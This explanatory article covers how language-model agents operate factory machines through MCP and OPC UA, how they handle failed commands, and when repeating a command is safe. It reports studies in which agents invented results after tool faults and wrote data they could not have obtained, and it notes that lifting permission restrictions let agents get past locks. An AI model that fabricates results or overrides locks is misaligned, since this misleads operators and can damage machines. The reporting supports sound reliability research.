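# How reliably language-model agents run production machines: failed commands, unsupported inputs and unclear instructions

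## How does a language model run a production machine?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, so it cannot read a thermometer or start a motor on its own. Engineers connect it to ordinary software that provides tools, which are functions that read a sensor, change a setting or start an operation. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as text. Research groups have used this arrangement to operate drills, mobile robots, coating machines and simulated assembly lines.

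Language models are attracting interest in manufacturing because customers now order smaller batches with more variation, and each new product means reprogramming the machines. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses for them: writing production sequences in advance, and operating live machines when something happens that no programmer foresaw. The second use is riskier because a mistake can spoil a workpiece or damage a machine before anyone has read what the model wrote.

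### From an operator's sentence to a tool call

Suppose an operator types "Drill a 10 mm hole in this stainless part and bring it to assembly." The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and enforces limits. The harness sends the message to the model with a list of the available tools. The model responds with either plain text for the operator or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A language model working in this loop is called an agent, and the loop normally stops when the model answers in plain text.

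For the drilling order, the loop might run four times: to look up a spindle speed, to drill, to send a robot with the part, and to report to the operator. The model chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one, without a prewritten sequence. Its only information about the machine is the text in the conversation, so Köhle and colleagues insert an updated summary of their factory before every pass, with the position of each part and the latest inspection results. The model then doesn't have to work out the current state from a long history of its own calls.

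The model can choose only among tools that somebody has described to it. These descriptions commonly follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server describes tools to a model and runs them on request. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That release is still current, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

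An MCP tool description has a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a schema, which fixes the arguments and their types. Here is an illustrative one for a drill, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out:

```json
{
  "name": "drill_hole",
  "description": "Drill one hole in the clamped workpiece. Look up the spindle speed first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
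    "properties": {
      "diameter_mm": { "type": "number", "description": "Drill diameter in mm, at most 50" },
      "spindle_rpm": { "type": "integer", "description": "Revolutions per minute" }
    },
    "required": ["diameter_mm", "spindle_rpm"]
  }
}
```

Once the model has chosen this tool and its arguments, the client (the part of the harness that talks to MCP servers) sends the server a request. This one leaves out a block of protocol metadata that real requests carry:

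```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "drill_hole",
    "arguments": { "diameter_mm": 10, "spindle_rpm": 800 }
  }
}
```

If all goes well, the server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Drilling finished." }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

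Software can use the schema to check that both arguments are present and are numbers, and the server's own code can refuse a diameter above 50 mm. Neither enforces the instruction to look up the speed first, so the order of the steps depends entirely on the model understanding and following that written instruction.

Likewise, the reply contains only a flag, `isError`, and a line of text that the server's programmer chose. When the drilling fails and the tool detects the failure, the flag is true and the text gives a reason. When the flag is false, the tool has reported no failure, but the drilling may still have failed.

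A server may also respond that it needs input from the user, such as a missing value or a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with that input attached. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Tool descriptions can include optional hints, for example that a tool only reads data or that repeating a call is harmless. The hints are not guaranteed to be true, and according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on them, clients should distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust.

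### From the tool call to the spindle

In a factory, a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads a machine's sensors and drives its motors and valves, repeating its program fast enough to keep up with the physical process. The MCP server is ordinary software on a different computer, so it has to pass the request on in a form the PLC accepts. One widely used form is OPC UA, a vendor-neutral industrial standard for reading and writing data and calling functions on machines.

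An OPC UA server, which often runs on the PLC itself, presents the machine as a tree of nodes, each with an identifier and a data type. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rig built around a Siemens PLC, on which "temperature" was the node `ns=4;i=12` and held a 16-bit whole number. Outside software can read such a node, write a new value to it, or call a method if the machine offers one. Under the OPC Foundation's *5.12.2 Call*, the standard's section on method calls, the caller sends the identifiers of an object and the method, along with a list of arguments, and gets back a status code and any output values. An argument of the wrong type or outside the permitted range produces a code that marks it as invalid.

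In the drilling example, the PLC would now bring the spindle up to 800 revolutions per minute and feed the drill into the part. Once the hole is finished, the result returns along the same path as the command, losing detail along the way. A sensor signal in the PLC becomes a status code, which the MCP server turns into the words "Drilling finished."

Hofmann and colleagues also traced a spoken command through a working machine that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. An operator said, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed." Speech-recognition software turned this into text, and Qwen3-VL 8B, a small model running on a local computer, produced two tool calls. The first raised the application speed by 20 percent. The second wrote "Apply Coating" into a variable that the PLC checks for commands. The PLC matched the words to a stored sequence and sent a job number to the robot's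 controller, and the robot began to spray. Meanwhile, the harness queried the model again for a spoken answer, which was "I increased the speed by 20% and started the process." The model based this answer on the results of the two writes while the robot was still working, so it could not report how the coating turned out. For that, the model can read status and failure messages from a separate feedback variable.

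Automation engineers already called a unit of machine work that outside software can start a "skill". *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues, 2022), which came from a working group with members from universities, research institutes and industry, defines a skill as "an executable implementation of an encapsulated (automation) function". The paper distinguishes a skill from a capability, which is the abstract description of what the function achieves, such as "drilling to a depth of at most 15 mm". The corresponding skill is the program that drills such a hole on a particular machine. In the paper's model, every skill exposes its parameters and follows a state machine, a fixed set of states with permitted moves between them, so that outside software can check how far the work has got.

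In the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, each skill is one OPC UA method. `MovePlate` shifts a plate one step along a conveyor belt, `Insert` puts a wooden block on it and `Inspect` checks the product. An MCP server for each part of the factory wraps these methods as tools. The model receives each tool's name, description and schema, and only the server holds the machine's network address and the exact form of its methods. An engineer who replaces a machine has to update its server but not the logic that coordinates the agents.

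### The drilling experiment

Engineers usually describe capabilities formally as ontologies, which are structured vocabularies that software can reason over. Writing them takes a lot of work, and few people have the training. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) tested whether plain-language comments read by a language model could replace ontologies, using real equipment at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

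The design uses two kinds of MCP server. A direct server does its work, such as a calculation or a unit conversion, on the computer that hosts it. A gateway server passes the call to an outside system, such as a database or a machine. The difference matters most when a call goes wrong. A wrong result from a direct server does no harm until something acts on it, but a faulty gateway call may already have moved a drill.

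The model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running in the company's Claude Desktop application, and it had three tools:

- a spindle-speed lookup, on a direct server, which took a material and a drill diameter and returned a recommended speed from a fixed table;
- a drilling operation on a real production system, which a gateway server started over OPC UA;
- transport by a mobile robot, a Neobotix MMO-700, which picked up workpieces and carried them between stations. Its tool used ROS 2, a software framework for robots.

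Vieira da Silva and colleagues then set four tasks.

| Scenario | The situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard order | The user gave a material and a diameter and wanted the drilled part at the assembly station | Looked up the speed, drilled at that speed, sent the robot to assembly |
| Unsupported diameter | The speed table had no entry for the diameter, and the agent received an error | Asked the user to choose a supported diameter, then continued |
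| Part at another station | The workpiece was not at the drill | Had the robot bring it to the drill, then proceeded as in the standard order |
| Material name | The user wrote "stainless steel" where the table lists "stainless", and the lookup returned an error | Repeated the lookup with "stainless", which worked |

The agent completed all four without any prewritten control flow. In the standard order, for example, the model itself decided to look up the speed before drilling. When it met the two errors, it asked the user about the wrong diameter but corrected the material name without asking. Both responses look sensible, since changing the diameter would produce a different hole, while the user very probably meant "stainless". But the model itself chose when to ask and when to substitute, and the choice might differ in another run or with another model.

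Both errors also occurred in the lookup tool, the only tool that does not move anything. Neither the drill nor the robot reported a failure in any of the four scenarios. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can recover from a bad input to a calculation, where trying again does no harm. It does not show what the same agent would do if a drill stopped halfway through a part.

The paper also does not report repeated runs or a failure rate, and an agent that fails one task in ten would still complete four in a row about two times in three. The paper describes the agent's "robust handling of ambiguous or invalid inputs" in its results, but its conclusion calls the work "only an initial validation" and states that "reliability and robustness remain an open challenge". One of its suggestions for later systems is to divide the work among several agents, with one checking another's plans.

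The way Vieira da Silva and colleagues write down constraints has a weakness that matters for any system of this type. A tool's code can enforce a limit on that tool, such as a maximum drill diameter of 50 mm, by returning an error when a call breaks it. But a rule that connects two tools, such as "use this only after that one", doesn't naturally belong in the code of either. The researchers put such rules in the text descriptions and rely on the model to follow them.

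### Where the chain can break

Errors can start with the operator's instruction, because it may have two meanings. Hofmann and colleagues gave 50 short commands to each of five models from 2025, which were connected to the PLC of a test rig. Each model carried out between 90 and 98 percent of the commands correctly. One command began "Drop motorspeed 5", which meant lowering the speed by 5, but GPT-5 nano set it to 5.

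Even when an instruction is clear, the model can call a tool with the wrong values. The most common mistake in the same test was a wrong sign (nine cases), usually a missing minus. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 passed 10 to the adjustment tool instead of −10, and the tool correctly carried out the call and sped the motor up.

After the model issues a call, the MCP server may reject it because the tool does not exist or a value is out of range, or the PLC may be unreachable. These are explicit errors, meaning failures that the tool reports to the model, so the model has some information to act on. A broken connection is harder to handle. If the OPC UA session ends while a method is running, the result is discarded under the standard, regardless of what the machine has done. The machine may therefore have drilled the hole even though the model receives no confirmation.

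The machine can also report success for work it did not do, which is called a silent fault. Köhle and colleagues built one into a section of conveyor belt in their simulation. The section accepted the command to move a plate and reported success, but the plate stayed where it was. The model received the same reply that a working belt would send.

Finally, the model can misread a valid result. When Hofmann and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B to raise the motor speed by 20 and write a word into a text field, it carried out both operations twice. Writing the word again did no harm, but the speed rose by 40 instead of 20. The researchers think the model probably misinterpreted the tool's reply in the message history.

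### How a fixed control program differs

In a conventional plant, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance, along with the response to each fault the plant should recover from. Köhle and colleagues agree that such programs handle fixed sequences reliably, but object that somebody must anticipate and code every recoverable condition. A fixed program for the Hamburg drilling cell would accept "stainless steel" only if a programmer had entered it as another name for "stainless", and it would fetch a part from the wrong station only if a programmer had written a branch for that case.

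A fixed program does the same thing every time it meets the same conditions, but an agent may not. Köhle and colleagues tested a single agent running Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, on the simplest order in their simulated factory, a plate with five identical blocks. The order takes at least 18 tool calls. The agent completed it in all ten runs, using between 18 and 24 calls. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers had left a little randomness in the model's choices so that it could try different ways out of a fault. The extra calls add a few seconds in a simulation, but on a real machine each one may be an extra movement.

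The program in the PLC stays in place when an agent runs the machine. In the design of Vieira da Silva and colleagues, the control logic inside each skill, including its states and safety behaviour, is unchanged. The model takes over only the layer above, choosing which skill runs next and with what values. Holger Kenn, who leads the AI working group of the industry body behind OPC UA, said in an announcement by the OPC Foundation (2026) that agents must offer "correctness and reliability as good or better than existing engineering approaches".

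Köhle and colleagues propose a cautious approach in which an agent works out the sequence of calls in a simulation and an engineer reviews the finished program before it reaches any hardware. The factory would then be running a fixed program again, which is predictable, but no agent would be available if a live machine developed a fault that nobody had planned for.

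## What does the model see when a command fails, and what does it do next?

When a machine rejects a command, the model receives a short error message, or sometimes nothing. Its next step depends heavily on that message. Engineers who connect a machine to an agent therefore have to decide what each error message will contain and make sure it reaches the model.

Most of the failures people report are explicit errors, where the tool itself indicates that something went wrong. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and found roughly 14,800 failures, 70 percent of which were explicit errors. The true share is probably lower, because people can only report the failures they notice.

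### Six sources of error

An error can start in the model's own call, in the machine, or on the connection between them. A drilling cell could produce all of these:

| Source | Example | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The model calls a tool that does not exist, or leaves out the diameter | For a missing argument, an error text. For an unknown tool, possibly nothing |
| Value out of range | The model asks for a 60 mm hole and the limit is 50 mm | An error text from the MCP server |
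| Machine not ready | The clamp is open, or the drill is still busy | A status code from the machine, which the MCP server turns into text |
| Lost connection | The network between the MCP server and the PLC fails | An error text from the MCP server, if the server itself is still reachable |
| Timeout | Drilling takes longer than the software waits | A text from the server or the harness, while the drill may still be turning |
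| Machine alarm | The coolant runs out between two calls | Nothing, until a tool reads the alarm or a later call fails |

When the machine itself rejects a command over OPC UA, the error starts as a status code, a 32-bit number with a standard name. The top two bits classify the result as good, uncertain or bad. `Bad_OutOfRange` means that a value is outside the permitted range, `Bad_TypeMismatch` means that it has the wrong data type, and `Bad_InvalidState` means that the object's current state does not allow the operation.

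The code does not include the limit or the reason the machine is busy, so the programmer of the MCP server has to add them to the reply. If the reply contains only the code's name, the model can infer that 60 mm is unacceptable but not that 50 mm would be fine.

Alarms need extra handling because no tool call triggers them. If the coolant runs out between two calls, the PLC raises an alarm, but the model has no open request that could return it. The model receives this information only when it next reads a status variable, when a later command fails, or when the harness adds the alarm to the conversation.

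### Protocol errors and tool-execution errors

MCP has two ways of reporting an error. A protocol error means that the request itself was unusable, for example because no tool has that name. The server sends it in place of a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: drill_holes" }
}
```

A tool-execution error means that the tool exists, but the work failed or the arguments were unacceptable. It arrives as an ordinary result with the error flag set:

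```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 9,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "diameter_mm must be at most 50." }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, the client should pass tool-execution errors to the model so it can correct itself. Passing on protocol errors is optional, because models are less likely to be able to fix them. The *Errors* page in the documentation for the protocol's official TypeScript software development kit defines a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". A model that gets a tool's name wrong may therefore receive no explanation unless the harness supplies one.

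Until late 2025, the specification was unclear about how a server should report an unacceptable value. It listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool-execution errors, and programmers interpreted this differently. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) illustrates the result with a flight-booking tool. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, would request a flight on a past date, receive no reason for the refusal, and send the same request three times.

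The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) adopted the proposal to treat every rejected argument as a tool-execution error, and the July 2026 version keeps this rule. A server that rejects a request for a 60 mm hole should now send the reason in a form that reaches the model, but a server written for an older version may still send a protocol error.

The reason in an error message is especially useful when a schema cannot express the rule. For example, a schema can set a fixed maximum of 50 mm but cannot easily express "no wider than the drill now in the spindle", because that limit changes whenever somebody changes the drill. The model may only find out about such a rule by breaking it and reading the error.

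A timeout may produce neither type of error. In its list of error codes, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a timeout inside the client's own software as an example of a purely local error. In that case the server has sent nothing, and any text the model receives comes from the harness, which has no information about whether the drill is still turning.

### IndustriConnect

An adapter translates between MCP and an industrial protocol, so it has to turn a machine's errors into something that a model can use. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *IndustriConnect*, wrote adapters for ten protocols and tested three of them: OPC UA; Modbus, an older protocol that keeps values in numbered registers; and MQTT, a messaging protocol. All three adapters reply with the same four fields:

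- `success`: whether the action had the expected outcome
- `data`: the values that came back from the machine
- `error`: the reason for a failure, in a form that software can read
- `meta`: timings, the machine's address and the number of attempts

The researchers tested the adapters by fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose. They ran seven faulty tasks 30 times each, for 210 runs. In one task they asked for a register that does not exist, and in another they tried to write text into an OPC UA value that must be a decimal number. The adapters returned a structured error in every run, without crashing, hanging or falsely reporting success.

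In another of the seven tasks, the researchers tried to write 70,000 to a Modbus register. The register has 16 bits, enough for whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, but 70,000 needs 17. Software that drops the extra bit would store 4,464 (70,000 − 65,536). If the register controlled a conveyor's speed, the belt would run at about a sixteenth of the requested speed, and the model would receive a report of success. The IndustriConnect adapter checks the range before it writes and rejects 70,000 with the error label `range_overflow`.

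Xavier and colleagues also stopped and restarted the simulated machines to see whether the adapters would reconnect. All three could reconnect when given three seconds. When given one second, the MQTT adapter failed every time because its software waits at least that long before trying again.

The experiment tested adapters without a language model. A fixed script sent the requests to simulated machines on the same computer, so repeating a task 30 times gives little more information than running it once. The tests also left out OPC UA method calls because the simulated server could not yet run them reliably. This gap is significant because `MovePlate`, `Insert` and the other skills in Köhle and colleagues' factory are all OPC UA methods.

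### Writing an error message that a model can use

Suppose an operator orders an 11 mm hole in a stainless part, and the spindle-speed table has no entry for that diameter. This would be a poor error message:

```text
Error: lookup failed. Check the configuration.
```

This would be a more useful one:

```text
No spindle speed for diameter_mm = 11 in "stainless".
Supported diameters: 8, 10, 12 mm. Nothing has moved.
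Ask the operator to choose one, then call get_spindle_speed again.
```

The poor message does not show whether the diameter or the material caused the failure. The drilling agent in Hamburg got both errors from the same lookup tool, and they needed different responses. The poor message also recommends a step that an agent without access to the configuration cannot take.

The useful message identifies the argument that caused the failure, so the model can leave the material unchanged. It also lists the diameters, so the model can offer those to the operator instead of trying values one after another. "Nothing has moved" means that another lookup is harmless, and the last line names a tool that the model can call.

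How much the wording of an error message matters depends on the error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models in September 2026, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. In 168 scenarios covering seven types of failure, they replayed a software task up to a chosen tool call, made the call fail, and let the model continue from the same point with different error texts.

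When the mistake was in the call itself, such as "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number, the wording of the error message made almost no difference, because the models could find the mistake by rereading the call. Even when the message was only "Operation failed," they completed on average between 80 and 98 percent of these tasks, depending on the type of mistake.

The wording of the error message made a large difference when the model could not see the cause in its own call. When a login had expired, for example, the models recovered 82 percent of the time if the message gave only the cause, and 45 percent of the time if it also recommended a terminal command. The models had no terminal, but they had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

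Xu and Wu also tested rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly. The message "Wait before retrying." led to 6 percent recovery, and most agents ended their turn. When the message named the call to repeat, recovery rose to 88 percent. An unsupported diameter probably belongs with these errors, because 11 is a valid number and the model cannot see the speed table.

Messages that an agent cannot act on are common. In the code of 150 widely used MCP servers, Xu and Wu found 67 messages about login details that included a next step. In 62 of them, that step was a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. Such steps suit the software developers who were the original readers. The equivalent in a factory might be "Reset the drive at the control cabinet." A technician can do that, but an agent can only pass the request on, so the message should include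 an instruction to do so.

### Five possible next moves

After an error, the model can do one of five things:

- Repeat the same call. This is right when the cause is temporary and a second attempt can do no harm, as when a speed lookup loses its connection.
- Correct the call. This is right when the error or the schema shows what was wrong, and the correction does not change what the operator wanted. Replacing "stainless steel" with "stainless" is an example.
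- Take another route. This is right when the tool cannot do the job but another permitted tool can, such as a second drill with the same capability.
- Ask. This is right when the remaining options would produce a different part, or when only a person has the missing information. The unsupported diameter is such a case.
- Stop and report. This is right when no permitted action would help, or when the state of the machine is unknown and another command could make things worse. A drill jammed in a workpiece is an example.

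In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort errors in a similar way. They treat a dropped connection as temporary, an empty field as fixable and a refused permission as final. They put missing files and failed programs in a fourth, ambiguous group, because the right response depends on the situation. They also warn that a timeout does not prove the operation failed, which makes repeating a command to a machine risky.

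After a command fails, models usually try the same tool again. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined what twelve models did immediately after their first failed call. Depending on the model, they called the same tool again in 44 to 76 percent of cases and gave up in fewer than 12 percent. The models that retried most often were not consistently the most successful.

### How often do agents recover?

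Several research groups measured recovery in 2026 by fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose. They all used software tools such as files, databases and web services rather than production machines. These experiments are easy to repeat because researchers can start every run with a fresh copy of the files. However, they leave out much of what makes machine errors difficult, since drilling into a part can't be undone.

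Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks with eight tools. They injected nine types of fault, including timeouts, refused permissions, locked databases and incomplete results, and designed another way to finish each task. Over 2,100 runs with faults, they compared each final answer with the known correct one.

| Model | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result | Invented a result |
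|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

"Invented" here means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In one run, an agent gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but invented results more than three times as often, so an agent with a good recovery rate may still invent results when it fails to recover.

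The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, agents invented a result in 38 percent of runs. When the error was explicit, such as a timeout or a missing file, they did so in 6 to 15 percent. Refused permissions were the hardest to overcome. Only 7 percent of those runs ended correctly, but in 78 percent the agent did not claim a result it did not have.

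To check that the returned data caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents invented a result in 35 percent of runs after misleading partial data and in 16 percent after a clear refusal. *AgentCheck* (2026), a paper on Mazumder and Lia's testing tool, also found that silent data faults were the main weakness of five agent configurations, ahead of crashes. These findings give machine builders a good reason to have tools report a failure clearly instead of returning whatever data they have.

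Kaynar and colleagues tried several ways to reduce how often the models made up values. An instruction never to do so lowered the share of runs with made-up values from 17.3 to 13.7 percent and barely changed the number of correct answers. A monitor that combined a stronger model with checks in ordinary code lowered the share to 10.8 percent and raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. Preventing the models from reasoning before they acted raised the share to 25.6 percent, while correct answers stayed about the same.

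The results are worse when a broken tool stays broken. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on the failures in their collection of discussion threads, and 91 percent of these faults were permanent. They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and three different harnesses, for 1,350 runs. Another model scored the completed work out of 10. The average fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them, and the larger model kept no more of its score than the smaller one. Part of this loss was probably unavoidable, because an agent may be unable to finish if the tool it needs never works again.

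Fixed recovery rules do not solve the problem either. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) contains 6,800 simulated tasks with faults such as timeouts, rate limits and changes to a tool's schema. Its published results are for three rule-based programs, not language models, and each program completed 25 percent of the 1,000 test tasks. Rules for repairing calls raised the measured recovery rate for timeouts from zero to 50 percent without increasing the share of timeout tasks completed, which stayed at about 50 percent.

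### Is the problem diagnosis or repair?

An agent may fail because it does not understand the error, or because it understands the error but cannot fix it. Tian and colleagues tried to separate these causes with 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Some tools no longer matched their documentation, for example, while others timed out or contradicted each other. Every task still had at least one route to the right answer. The best of the twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51 percent, and GPT-5.4 completed 45 percent.

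The researchers then took 200 of the tasks and gave five models a second chance after each failure. In one version, the model received ten more rounds of tool calls but no new information, which raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. In the other, the model received a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools, and the success rate rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 52 percent with extra rounds and 84 percent with an explanation.

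Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. Their results support this for the faults they tested, but they also call the explanations "recovery hints", so some explanations may have helped with the repair too. Even with the explanations, the models did worse than they had with working tools.

For other errors, agents need to be told how to fix the problem as well as what caused it. In one of Xu and Wu's tests, a service refused an action until the agent logged in again. When the message correctly explained that the permission was missing, none of the five models connected this to the login tool they already had, and none recovered. When the message named the tool, they recovered 53 percent of the time.

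Sometimes the agent lacks the means to make a repair. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they removed this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on tasks with refused permissions rose from 10 to 82 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0 to 4 percent. The test used disposable files, but on a production machine the same behaviour could override a lock that an engineer had set for a good reason.

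### Does it matter how the error arrives?

The same error text can have different effects depending on where it appears in the conversation. Normally the harness adds it as the result of the failed tool call. The harness can also repeat the error in a separate note, written as if from the user, and can keep or delete the failed call.

Woo and colleagues compared these options on 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, beginning with six models and 60 invented scenarios. The right response to a temporary error was to repeat the call, but five of the six models did so in at most 37 percent of cases when the error appeared only as a tool result. When a note about the error replaced the failed call, the same five models almost always chose correctly.

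When the failed call was deleted, Llama 3.1 8B kept calling tools after errors it could not fix. It did not stop in any of 60 attempts, even when told "Do not call any tool again." When the failed call stayed and the note followed it in a new user message, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama 3.3 70B behaved similarly. It stopped correctly in 95 percent of cases with the ordinary tool result, in 2 percent when a note replaced the failed call, and in 100 percent when the call stayed and the note followed it. For the other models, it made little difference on average whether the note replaced the failed call or followed it.

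The researchers then built software that recognises errors and adds a note with advice. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberately broken tools, it raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by about 10 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another set of 24 longer tasks. The software gave the right advice for only 30 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was told exactly what had gone wrong did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its advice in the ordinary tool result. Whoever writes the tool for a machine usually knows what kind of error has occurred, and should include that in the tool's result.

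The software also helped agents report a problem instead of making up data. In a small test, an agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the added note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3 8B reported the problem in 67 percent of its runs and Qwen3 32B in 50 percent. In the rest of their runs, they wrote a result file with data that they could not have obtained.

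### Does recovery advice help?

Advice can also make an agent give up too early. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with agents that had to read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. The main experiment had 1,944 planned runs with three older OpenAI models. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either advice or a neutral reminder to take one more turn. The advice listed the unfinished steps and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." Both groups received an extra turn, so the comparison shows the effect of the message.

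The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points but made no clear difference to GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1. In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral reminder but failed with the advice, and all 20 involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. Each time, the agent reported that the task was incomplete and made no further tool calls, although a short wait would have been enough. The instruction to report a blocked step may have caused this, but Gupta could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

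Gupta then changed the advice to include which operations had actually taken place. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, the agent created the correct issue and report in 161 of 192 runs with the new advice, compared with 142 with a neutral reminder. The improvement may have come from the information, the suggested next step, or both. On a production machine, the equivalent would be to report that the clamp has closed but the drill has not started. The code and full records of these experiments are not public, so other researchers cannot yet check the details.

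### What has changed in newer models?

Some of these weaknesses have disappeared in newer models, at least on simple tasks. Gupta repeated the GitLab experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using faults such as a request that was never sent and a successful change whose confirmation was lost. Both models completed every recoverable case with a known outcome without advice. GPT-4o mini completed only 67 of its 96 runs under the same conditions, although some of those runs were impossible to complete. Kaynar, Tian and their colleagues also measured earlier models, so their failure rates are probably higher than those of the best current models on the same tasks.

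Newer models can still follow bad advice too closely. In an earlier study by Gupta, GPT-6.1 Sol never did better with advice than with a neutral reminder. It did worse in 17 of 215 comparisons, all of which involved a series of temporary server errors.

Xu and Wu found a stronger effect in GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the newest generation they tested. When the message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra recovered from an expired login 75 percent of the time, about the same as the older GPT-5.5. When the message also recommended a terminal command that the agent could not run, GPT-5.5 still recovered 58 percent of the time, but GPT-6 Astra did so only 6 percent of the time. In most of these failures, GPT-6 Astra left the repair to the user, even though it had a suitable login tool. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally. When a smaller model deleted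 the recommendation before GPT-6 Astra received the message, its recovery rate returned to 75 percent.

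## When is it safe to repeat a command to a machine?

Suppose an agent calls `drill_hole` and the call times out after 30 seconds. The command may never have reached the drill, the drill may still be turning, or the hole may be finished and only the confirmation missing. The model receives the same timeout message in all three cases. The agent should send the command again if it never arrived, but otherwise a repeat may drill a second hole. Repeating other commands could add a second dose of a chemical or move a part twice as far as intended.

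Even if timeouts are rare, an agent will cause errors whether it always repeats timed-out commands or never does. If, for illustration, 1 percent of commands time out and the machine carries out 60 percent of those anyway, then repeating every timed-out command makes the machine carry out 6 in every 1,000 commands twice, while never repeating them leaves 4 in every 1,000 undone.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how nine models act when they have no confirmation that an action has finished. The tests, run in September 2026, used simulated services for billing, e-mail and similar work. Li compared the agents' actions in 25,930 runs with a hidden record of what the services had done. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs when it had finished and only the confirmation was missing, and in 56 percent when the request was still in progress.

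Some client software also repeats timed-out requests automatically, before the model receives anything. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. A harness for machines should switch off automatic retries for any command that is unsafe to repeat.

### Absolute settings

The command "set speed to 120" leaves a motor at 120 whether an agent sends it once or five times. It is idempotent, which means that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Increase speed by 20" is not idempotent, because it takes a motor from 100 to 120 the first time and to 140 the second. The doubled speed change in Hofmann and colleagues' test came from repeating a command of this second kind, which changes the speed relative to its current value.

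Engineers can avoid many duplicate actions by giving agents tools that take a target instead of a change. For example, "move to 300 mm" can replace "move 50 mm to the right", and "fill to 500 g" can replace "add 100 g".

Repeating a command that sets a fixed speed can be unsafe if conditions change between the two attempts. If the first command sets a drill's speed to 120 and an operator then lowers it to 90, a repeat puts it back to 120. A command may also do more than its name suggests. Conference slides by Munjal describe a function called `ensure_user` that seemed safe to repeat but replaced an access key on every call, so three retries locked out three connected systems. A drill's `set_speed` could also reset a parts counter each time. It would be a mistake to give such a tool the Model Context Protocol's `idempotentHint`, which indicates that repeating a call is harmless.

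### A job number for each command

Some commands, such as ejecting a part, have no target value. For these, a unique job number lets the controller distinguish a repeat from a new order. Software engineers call such a number an idempotency key. It works like this:

1. The harness creates job 4711 and stores the number before sending anything.
2. It sends the drilling command with that number.
3. The controller finds that 4711 is new, records it and starts drilling.
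4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same command with the same number.
5. The controller finds 4711 in its records and returns the job's status without drilling again.

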